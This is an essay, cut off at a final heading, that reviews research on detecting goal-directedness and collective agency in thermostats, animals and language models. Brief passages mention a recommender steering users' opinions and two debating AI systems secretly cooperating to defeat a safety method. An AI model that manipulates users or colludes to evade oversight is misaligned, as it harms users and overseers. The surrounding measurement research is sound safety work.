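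A thermostat shows what a better test has to do. Set to 20 degrees, it switches a heater on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warmer. One night, someone secretly replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat carries on as before, so it now runs the cooler in a cold room and turns it off in a warm one. In both cases, the other setting would leave the room closer to 20 degrees. Someone who saw only what happened after the swap might conclude that the thermostat wanted the room to be as far from 20 degrees as possible.

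### Goals and mistakes

A defender of the thermostat could say that it still wants 20 degrees and is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone cannot settle this kind of question. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior π:

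p(R) = π

An observer sees only π, and many combinations of p and R produce it. At least four fit the thermostat while it still has its heater:

| Goal | How the thermostat pursues it |
|---|---|
| Keep the room near 20 degrees | Always chooses the better setting |
| Keep the room away from 20 degrees | Always chooses the worse setting |
| Switch on when cold and off when warm, for its own sake | Always does what it likes best |
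| None | Follows a fixed rule |

More observation does not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a combination. The program for the second row is barely longer than the one for the first, since it only reverses the goal and the planner. The programs for the third and fourth rows are little longer than a description of the behavior itself.

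A realistic account of a person would probably need a longer program. For example, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to include its strength in each case. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account needs a longer program, but they don't prove it. Their proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short.

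They conclude that anyone who infers goals from behavior must add assumptions about what people are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make. People make such assumptions all the time, and they often agree about what others want because their assumptions are the same. So the result doesn't make every goal equally believable, but the assumptions behind a test for agency have to come from somewhere other than the behavior being tested.

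### Agents against devices

One response is to make the goal compete with an explanation that has no goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two sets of hypotheses. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

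P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)]

The probability of each set is divided among all its members. An observer who adds a separate goal to fit every possible behavior must therefore give each goal very little probability, and the agent explanation loses its advantage.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. A device chose its next move from its last move and what was in front of it. This gave 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion possible rules. Their results imply the following odds:

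| What the triangle did | Odds |
|---|---|
| Went straight to a balloon | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 12 to 1 for a device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | A trillion to 1 for a device, if agents never change goals |
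| The same path | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent, if they can |

The last two rows describe the same movements and differ only in the observer's idea of an agent. Huge odds therefore don't guarantee that the verdict is right, because they only compare how well the listed explanations fit.

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because the rule "switch on when cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple and predict the same behavior. If a cooler replaces the heater, the predictions differ in a cold room, where the rule predicts "on" and the goal predicts "off". Suppose each explanation gives its predicted action a 90 percent chance. Each time the thermostat switches on, the odds in favor of a device grow by a factor of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Starting from even odds, they reach about 59,000 to 1 after five such readings.

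But the swap was secret, and an agent that didn't know about it would also switch on at first. If the observer thinks an agent would need five readings to notice, the odds stay even until the sixth. If the observer allows for an agent that never notices, the odds never shift. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since a goal combined with a permanent false belief can produce the same behavior as a rule with no goal.

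### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water perfectly, so assuming that its goal is to stop water would predict its behavior very well. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would not change. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

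Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75 percent of the time and slides the opposite way 25 percent of the time. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start going left once it has learned about the change. It should also go left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 percent of the time. A mouse that simply liked turning right would keep turning right in both cases.

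A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching that goal. The experimenter makes the cheese arrive by chance, no matter where the mouse is standing. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of reaching cheese.

The thermostat fails this test because it keeps its old rule when the heater becomes a cooler. Kenton and colleagues add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They reason the same way about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy usually would not change.

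The test can also reveal an influence that a system's designers missed. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, not for actual clicks. They thought this would remove its incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model usually learns from past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would predict different clicks and training would produce a different recommender. By the test's criterion, the system therefore influences people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

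The test is fair only if the system can find out about the change, so a secret swap is a poor test on the first night and a better one after a month. Even then, failure is ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method works for agents that always respond in the best possible way, but a real animal may want something and still be slow to learn. Passing is better evidence, though a simple device can pass if its designers anticipated the change. A thermostat with the extra instruction "reverse the switch if the room keeps getting further from 20 degrees" would still work if its heater were replaced with a cooler. The instruction wouldn't help if someone installed a humidifier instead. The more kinds of change a system can handle, the less likely it is that its designers prepared it for each one.

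### How much does a goal help to predict?

Kenton's test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead turn Dennett's standard of successful prediction into a number. They build a model of how a system would act if it had a certain goal, and measure how much better the model predicts the system's actions than random guessing does:

score = average of [ln(probability the model gives to the action taken) − ln(1/number of possible actions)]

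The model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the value of the action for the goal and β is how consistently the system pursues that goal. The observer chooses the β that best predicts the system's actions. If β is zero, every action is equally likely, and if β is very large, the best action gets nearly all the probability.

Suppose a mouse can see which of two squares holds the cheese and goes there 80 percent of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the score is

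0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest score possible with two actions. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, because a longer record can contain more evidence of a goal. Achieving a harder goal also provides more evidence. In a small grid world with a cliff, a program trained to reach a single square scored 37.8 for that goal. When the goal covered two squares, the score fell to 21.4, because more kinds of behavior would have succeeded.

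The thermostat with its heater always makes the better choice for keeping the room near 20 degrees, so it scores 0.69 for each decision. If someone disconnects the heater, the score is zero, because the thermostat can no longer affect the room. If a cooler replaces the heater, the score is 0.69 again, because the thermostat now makes the worse choice every time, and a model with a negative β, which describes a system that works against the goal, predicts this perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures how unlikely it is that a system does so well or so badly by accident, and they suggest making it negative for any system that does worse than chance. The thermostat's score would then change from +0.69 to −0.69 when the cooler replaces the heater, which would show that its rule had served the goal only because of what was attached to it.

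MacDermott and colleagues avoid goals invented to fit a system's behavior by letting the observer exclude the system's own actions from its possible goals. Otherwise, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation would get the highest score for having the goal of acting as it does. For the same reason, measuring how far a language model is directed toward the text it writes would tell us little.

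The score also depends on the conditions in which the observer collected the data. A goal may predict well only because it usually correlates with the real one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing those conditions and measuring the score again might distinguish the two goals. This would combine their measure with Kenton's test.

### Language models building towers

A system can also fail at a task because it is not capable enough, even if it is trying hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

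GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimeters. If a model measures blocks accurately enough to average 17 centimeters but actually averages 16.5, it gains 1.5 of the 2 centimeters it could have gained over random choice, and its score is 0.75. A weak model can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

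Everitt and colleagues first tested how well each model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 percent of the block's height, but the model could repeat it, and averaging four measurements would halve the error. The researchers then compared this result with the model's performance when measuring was part of a larger job. In a second task, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while the program sometimes changed its actions at random or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these.

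Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully use its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly stable property of the models.

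These models are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking. The method addresses part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by measuring ability separately. This assumes that models try at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large ones. A model that was equally careless on both would seem less able and could get a perfect score. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that had learned in training to keep its answers short might be pursuing brevity very effectively when it stopped taking measurements.

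### Looking inside

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity as well as its behavior. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grids written as text. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, but did equally well when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to how particular grids looked.

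Arghal and colleagues tested a model in grid puzzles. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. They then removed the door and left the useless key. The model still picked up the key on 17 percent of its attempts. Only about 3 percent of its moves were wrong, but 75 percent of those were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 percent of these grids and in 76 percent of matching grids without a key, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of about 100 pairs. Keys usually matter in puzzles like this, so the model may have picked one up out of something like habit. It may also have wanted the key or believed it would need it, and its moves alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

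Arghal and colleagues therefore trained separate programs to read information from the model's internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map of the grid, including the model's own position and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid can be right on the model's map, in which case the error is in the map rather than in the pursuit of the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof does not rule out this kind of evidence, because it concerns observers who see only behavior. Opening the thermostat would show that nothing inside it represents what the heater does, so it has no belief about the heater that could be mistaken.

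Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, go further and argue that purely behavioral tests are circular. If researchers infer agency only from behavior, then behaving like an agent becomes all there is to being one. Kagan and colleagues instead classify systems by how they process information, where I is the input, R the response and T the rule that connects them:

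Class I: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + noise

Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)] + noise

Class III: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + noise, and T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R(t))

A Class I system passes on its input, perhaps strengthened or weakened, and has no memory. A Class II system transforms its input by a fixed rule and may have a memory. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes in response to what the system has done. Kagan and colleagues propose that every agent must belong to Class III, though not everything in Class III is an agent. One of their Class III examples is a simulated electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity, which few people would call an agent.

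The thermostat could not adapt to the cooler because its rule was fixed, so the proposal identifies a real limitation. But the classes are less clear than the equations make them look. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are usually two names for the same thing. In their simulation of a thermostat, a clock controls the switch regardless of the input, which no working thermostat would do. They also detect memory and adaptation by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs over time, which is also a behavioral test.

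The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how someone describes a system. The self-adjusting component's sensitivity changes, but the equations governing that change stay the same. The component belongs to Class III if its sensitivity counts as part of the rule, but to Class II if its sensitivity counts as part of the memory, because the whole system then follows one fixed rule.

The charge of circularity is strongest against tests that rely only on observation. Kenton's test is less open to it because it involves predicting what a system will do in conditions the observer has not yet created, and the prediction can be wrong.

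### Where does the system end?

Abel and colleagues argue that choices like this are unavoidable. They use an account of agency based on the work of Barandiaran and colleagues, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before judging any of these four conditions, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of choosing a boundary. When someone feels their way with a stick, the stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.

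Each of the tests needs some choices of this kind in advance:

| Test | What the observer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | The system's inputs and outputs, and lists of possible goals and rules |
| Kenton and colleagues | The variables to include, and changes that the system can learn about |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Which variables are decisions, and which the system might care about |
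| Everitt and colleagues | The goal, and a way to divide the task into parts |
| Kagan and colleagues | The inputs and outputs, and what counts as part of the rule |

A poor choice of variables can give a wrong answer. If the observer of Kenton's mouse leaves out the cheese, the test will identify the mouse's position as the thing it wants. MacDermott and colleagues also show that Kenton's method can find an agent in one description of a mouse but not in another that differs only in which variables the observer labels as mechanisms. Mechanisms are the parts of a model that set how the others behave.

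Whether a system is an agent can depend on these choices and still be a matter of fact once they are made. A passenger's speed, for example, is a fact once someone has said whether they mean relative to the train or to the ground. In the same way, it is a fact that the thermostat on its own does not adapt to the cooler. Agency therefore need not be a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system, which Kagan and colleagues say would follow if the choices were arbitrary. Some frames are also better than others, so the choices need not be arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues call them that. Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose the frame that predicts or explains most. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame to future work.

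The boundary is the most important choice because it determines which system the other choices apply to. The thermostat alone fails Kenton's test, but the thermostat and its designers together pass. The thermostat and the household also pass if someone wakes up cold, finds the cooler and puts the heater back. Almost anything will pass if the boundary is wide enough to include a person who cares about the result. An observer who finds that a large system adapts should therefore remove its parts one at a time and repeat the swap. If the room stays cold whenever the family is away, the agent was in the family, not the thermostat.

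The same procedure would give a different result if a language model controlled the heating. Even after training, the model could read in its instructions that the heater was now a cooler, and it would probably reverse how it used the switch, even if nobody was in the house. If it did so only when the instructions mentioned the change, the observer would have to decide whether to count the person who wrote them as part of the system.

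## How can one test whether many parts form one agent?

A test of a single system starts from a boundary that the observer has already drawn, but for a group that boundary is in dispute. Ten language models working on one problem might be ten agents, one agent, or both. An experimenter can change something about the members and check whether a model that treats them as a single agent still predicts what happens. An observer who cannot intervene can measure whether the members together carry information about the group's future that none of them carries alone. This measurement is often easier, but many systems without goals also carry such information.

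### Replacing a group with one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as a collective agent if treating it as one rational agent with a goal successfully predicts its behavior. This is Dennett's standard applied to groups, except that the predictions must also hold when someone intervenes. The paper makes this exact using causal abstraction, which replaces a detailed model with a simpler one that still correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the detailed system.

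Suppose a bakery company has three shops. The detailed model describes each shop's manager, and the simple one describes only the company. The investigator has to decide which parts of the detailed model correspond to each part of the simple one, and then supply two translations. One, τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones, such as three shops' prices into an average price. The other, ω, turns detailed interventions into simple ones, such as a rise in each shop's flour bill into a rise in the company's costs. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that has a translation,

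τ(outcome of y in the detailed model) = outcome of ω(y) in the simple model

If the equation holds and the simple model contains an agent that always chooses what is best for its goal, the investigator can treat the group as that agent. To exclude goals for which all outcomes are equally good, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if some change elsewhere in the model would change how it acts.

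### An actor and a critic

The main example is a common kind of learning program in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, so neither has the goal of getting reward.

In a simple version, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the world ends up in one of two states, also 0 and 1. Let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in each state, and let s₀ and s₁ be the chances that each action leads to state 1. An accurate critic's prediction for action a is

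q_a = (1 − s_a)r₀ + s_a r₁

and the actor takes the action with the higher prediction.

| Situation | r₀, r₁ | s₀, s₁ | q₀, q₁ | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.38, 0.56 | 1 |
| The rewards swap | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.62, 0.44 | 0 |
| Action 0 usually leads to state 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.74, 0.56 | 0 |

A single agent that wanted only reward would make the same choice as the pair in every row, because an accurate prediction of the reward equals the reward's true average. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of r and s, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the pair.

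This solves a puzzle about incentives. A standard method for identifying incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has any reason to influence the state of the world. But together they steer the world toward whichever state is rewarded, so an investigator who checked the parts separately would miss this. Kenton and colleagues had suggested drawing the pair as one agent but did not explain why this was justified.

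The result depends on the critic's ability to relearn. If someone freezes the critic's predictions at 0.38 and 0.56 and then swaps the rewards, the actor will keep choosing action 1, although action 0 now gives more reward. The one-agent model cannot predict this because it has nothing that corresponds to the critic and so cannot represent an intervention on it. The pair behaves like a reward-seeking agent under the interventions that the proof covers, but may not under others.

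### Five countries that vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens vote on how much it pollutes. Every citizen gains from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world's total. The researchers changed how much individual citizens wanted to pollute, as a tax or a campaign might, and tested whether a model with one agent per country could predict the new pollution levels.

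They compared three ways of voting. Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, make payments that remove any reason to lie, and get the level with the highest total benefit. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle of the levels its citizens want. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides.

Ignoring the rest of the world, suppose three citizens most want 1, 2 and 6 units of pollution, and each one's loss equals the square of the distance from their ideal. VCG gives the average, 3, and the median is 2. If a tax lowers the third citizen's ideal from 6 to 3, VCG gives 2 and the median stays at 2. Under either rule, someone who knows the citizens' preferences can predict what the country will do. Under a random dictator, the outcome could be any of the three citizens' ideals.

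In the full simulation, the researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to translate changes in citizens into changes in countries, then tested it on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicted the pollution that would occur if nobody's preferences changed.

| Voting method | Reduction in error | Average error of baseline | Average error of one-agent-per-country model |
|---|---|---|---|
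| VCG | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The VCG result mainly checks the estimation method. Adding up the citizens' benefits gives a formula of the same form as a single agent's, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that the one-agent model was exactly right. The median voting result is more informative because there is no such guarantee. The model fails under the random dictator because the outcome depends on a draw whose result is not available to the model. After the draw, the country acts like the one citizen who was selected.

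The percentages are weaker evidence of agency than they look. In the model, country c pollutes at the level

q_c = α_c/2 − δ_c Q

where Q is the world's total, α_c measures how much the country wants to pollute, and δ_c measures how strongly it responds to the total. For any pollution levels at all, setting α_c = 2(q_c + δ_c Q) makes the equation true. The network could choose a new α_c for each country in each case, using information about the citizens of all five. It could therefore have predicted pollution well even if the countries did not behave like agents, as long as pollution depended on citizens' preferences in some regular way. A harder test would estimate each country's wishes from its own citizens alone, then change preferences abroad and see whether the country responded as predicted.

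### How free should the translation be?

A similar problem affects attempts to find algorithms inside neural networks. Researchers replace part of a network's internal activity on one input with its activity on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They usually allow only linear translations between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm. The paper also reports a perfect match between untrained language models and an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something, although the models cannot do this task.

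This proof shows that a successful translation means little if the investigator could have found one for anything, though it is about neural networks and does not show that every crowd is an agent. Sutter and colleagues also found that as training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, so a translation's simplicity may itself be evidence. Researchers disagree about how simple it has to be. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some think that permitting only linear translations is still too permissive, and others think it is too restrictive.

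Jørgensen and colleagues require only that each part of the simple model be translated from the matching part of the detailed one, and leave any further limits to the context. In the voting simulation, the preferences of all 1,000 citizens form a single part, so the requirement still allowed the network to use preferences from all five countries to set each country's wishes.

### What shared goals and fixed rules cannot do

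Members of a group can all want the same thing without forming one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 and 1, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 and 0, because either would lose by switching alone. The one-agent model does not allow for this second outcome, so it is not a valid abstraction. It becomes valid if each agent chooses assuming the other will respond in the best way, since both then choose 1.

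Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules out collective agency in some cases. Suppose that a one-agent model is a valid abstraction of a group and that every intervention in the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the real system. The group is not a non-trivial agent if two further assumptions hold:

- Each member's rule for acting is fixed, whatever changes elsewhere.
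- The simple model keeps every distinction in the information that the group acts on.

A group whose members never change their rules has no way to change its own. This assumes that the group is described in enough detail, because a vague description can make a fixed rule appear to change. For example, suppose a thermostat switches on below 15 degrees, but a simple model records only whether the room is below 20. In a cold winter, most readings below 20 are also below 15, so the thermostat is usually on when the model records "below 20". In a mild winter, it is usually off. The thermostat would seem to have changed its rule between the two winters, though only the weather had changed.

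The result could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other, since the method can fail if they secretly cooperate. But it does not cover groups whose members adjust their rules to each other, where collective agency is most plausible. Jørgensen and colleagues hope for a fuller theory.

### Information that no part carries alone

Information decomposition does not require an intervention. It starts from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit of uncertainty.

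Synergy is information that parts carry only together. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the exclusive-or rule gives "yes" if they differ and "no" if they match. Seeing one coin leaves the chance of "yes" at 50 percent, so each coin alone gives 0 bits about the answer. Seeing both settles it, so together they give 1 bit. Redundancy is the same information carried by more than one part. If two displays copy the same clock, which shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, each display gives 1 bit about what the clock shows, and both together still give only 1 bit.

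In general, what two parts X₁ and X₂ reveal about an outcome Y splits into four amounts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Mutual information gives only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers need a separate definition of one of them. One common choice defines redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts of information that the parts give individually. This works for exclusive-or and the clock, but it can fail in other cases. If the outcome is a list of how two coins landed, each coin gives 1 bit and both together give 2. The rule counts 1 bit as redundant and so leaves 1 bit of synergy, although each coin determines only its own entry in the list.

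Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, used these ideas to define when a whole has a property that helps to predict its future beyond what its parts reveal separately. Their practical criterion for a property V of a system with n parts is

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X_n now; V next)]

A positive Ψ is enough to establish such a property. In one example, a row of bits changes at random, except that its parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) usually stays the same. If the parity stays the same 90 percent of the time, the current parity gives 0.53 bits of information about the next one. No single bit in the row gives any, so Ψ = 0.53.

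A negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every part that has it. Suppose ten parts each hold a copy of the same clock and a random bit of their own, and the parity of the random bits (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones) never changes. The clock's next value and the parity together contain 2 predictable bits. Each part alone predicts only the clock's bit, so Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8, even though the parity is pure synergy. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* by adding shared information back. Here, their simplest correction adds the clock's bit nine times, which gives +1. The original and corrected measures can lead to different conclusions about the same simulated flock.

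### Ten language models guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these measures to groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. In each round, every model guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The models cannot communicate and are not told how many others there are. Their only feedback is whether the total was too high or too low.

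Models do badly in this game if they all respond in the same way. If the target is 104 and all ten models guess 10, the total is 100. If they all then guess 11, it is 110. The group will keep alternating between totals that are too low and too high unless the models guess different numbers, for example if six guess 10 and four guess 11.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended repeatedly guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each model a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The "theory of mind" prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess, consider their roles, and complement them.

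To interpret high synergy scores, Riedl compared them with scores from scrambled records. One method swapped guesses among the models within each round. This kept each round's total the same but changed which model had made which guess, so if the score fell, it must have depended on lasting individual roles. Another method cut the record into blocks of two rounds and shuffled the blocks to break coordination over longer periods. According to the appendix, all ten models' guesses moved together in this shuffle, so it does not separate what one model did from what the others did in the same round. A score above this baseline could therefore reflect each model's own habits over time. Riedl also removed trends and compared the groups with simulated players who ignored one another.

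| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Did three models together predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Did a third model add to the best pair's prediction? | Slightly | No | No |

Models with personas settled into more distinct roles, and those told to think about others did so even more. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). This makes sense because members have to pursue the same total with different guesses.

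Riedl concludes that the theory of mind prompt turned collections of models into integrated, goal-directed groups. The evidence for integration is good, since only these groups' errors became predictable from three members' guesses. But most of that predictability came from pairs, and Riedl describes the groups' shared state as redundant. The evidence for synergy is less stable. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed at the 5 percent level, fewer than expected by chance, although a test that combined all the groups was highly significant. The comparison between prompts also depended on the baseline. The theory of mind groups were the only ones without significant synergy between pairs when Riedl sorted guesses into three sizes instead of two and removed simple trends (p = 0.991), but the only ones with significant synergy when Riedl instead subtracted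 the behavior of players who ignored one another (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second test stricter because it removes what independent players would do anyway.

Four other models gave mixed results. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B solved the game 11 percent of the time with the plain prompt and 5.5 percent with the theory of mind prompt, while groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved it 60 and 71 percent of the time. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned endlessly about what the other group members might be doing. It improved when Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept switching between guesses.

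*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, cites the experiment in its discussion of "emergent collective agency". It describes Riedl's models as forming goal-directed units with roles that nobody assigned. Nobody assigned particular roles, but the theory of mind prompt included an instruction to complement one another, and every prompt stated the group's goal. The experiment is therefore better evidence that instructions can produce coordination than that a group can acquire a goal its members lack. Riedl also warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought.

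### A standard for claims of emergence

People who work on AI often say that a system is "more than the sum of its parts" without saying how they would know if they were wrong. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) proposed that a system's behavior should count as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task.

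They ask researchers to report what they counted as the parts, which outcome they tried to predict and how far ahead, and how they defined redundancy. Researchers should also test their methods on cases with known answers, including exclusive-or and copying, and compare their results with those from scrambled data. These requirements address real weaknesses, such as synergy estimates that change with the definition of redundancy. An "and" gate gives "yes" only if both inputs are "yes". With fair, independent inputs, it has 0.5 bits of synergy if redundancy is defined as the smaller of the amounts of information that each input alone gives about the output, but 0.31 bits by another method that Riedl and Rosas describe.

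Full decomposition also becomes impractical at about six parts. Two parts give four amounts to calculate, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579, and six give more than 7.8 million. Researchers therefore study pairs or triplets, or calculate a single summary of the balance between synergy and redundancy. Either method can miss something. For example, if an outcome depends on whether ten bits contain an odd number of ones, no group of nine or fewer gives any information about it, so a study of pairs would find no synergy.

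Riedl and Rosas see causal abstraction as complementary to their approach. They rank detecting synergy as the weakest evidence, finding where it is and what causes it as stronger, and controlling it and predicting when it will occur as the strongest.

### Synergy without a goal

Even strong evidence of synergy is not evidence of an agent. An exclusive-or gate has as much synergy as two bits can have about a third, but it has no goals. *Greater than the parts*, a review of this approach, reports that moving patterns in the Game of Life pass the test for emergence. In this simulation, each square on a grid turns on or off depending on how many of its neighbors are on. Rosas and colleagues also found emergence in simulated birds that follow only three rules about their neighbors, provided that the birds avoid one another moderately.

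The result also depends on what the observer counts as a part. An observer could describe the two coins by how the first one landed and whether they match, instead of by how each one landed. This description contains the same information, but one part (whether the coins match) now determines the exclusive-or by itself, so the synergy is gone. Rosas and colleagues accept that emergence is always relative to a choice of parts.

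Synergy is also an average over many moments. Varley (2022) shows in *Flickering Emergences* that a property that is informative on average can mislead in particular states. The row of bits usually stays odd or even, but one step in ten breaks this pattern. At those steps, an observer who relied on the pattern would do worse than one who guessed.

The causal test comes closer to what "agent" means because it includes a goal, but it is harder to carry out. The investigator has to be able to intervene, which is easy with programs and rarely possible with countries. The investigator also has to propose which parts belong together, and ten parts can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Measures of synergy and redundancy could help in choosing which groups to test.

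Riedl's game would be a good place to try this. With a target of 104, a single agent in charge of all ten guesses would soon settle on a combination such as six tens and four elevens. A one-agent model would therefore be wrong about any group that kept going back and forth between 100 and 110, even if all ten players had the same goal. Once a group had found the answer, an experimenter could secretly fix one player's guess at 20 and let the game continue. The other nine would then need a total of 84, which they could reach with six nines and three tens but not with nine identical guesses. If a one-agent model predicted the group's recovery and its speed better than a model of ten separate players did, the result would be evidence of a single agent in a way that the synergy scores could not be.

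## How do these intuitions affect judgments about AI systems?

The players in Riedl's game could submit only numbers, but most AI systems write in ordinary language, and people judge them largely by what they write. Fluent text can lead people to credit a chatbot with feelings it may not have. It can also keep them focused on the one program that writes to them when the goal belongs to a larger system, most of which produces no text.

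### Chatbots that answer back

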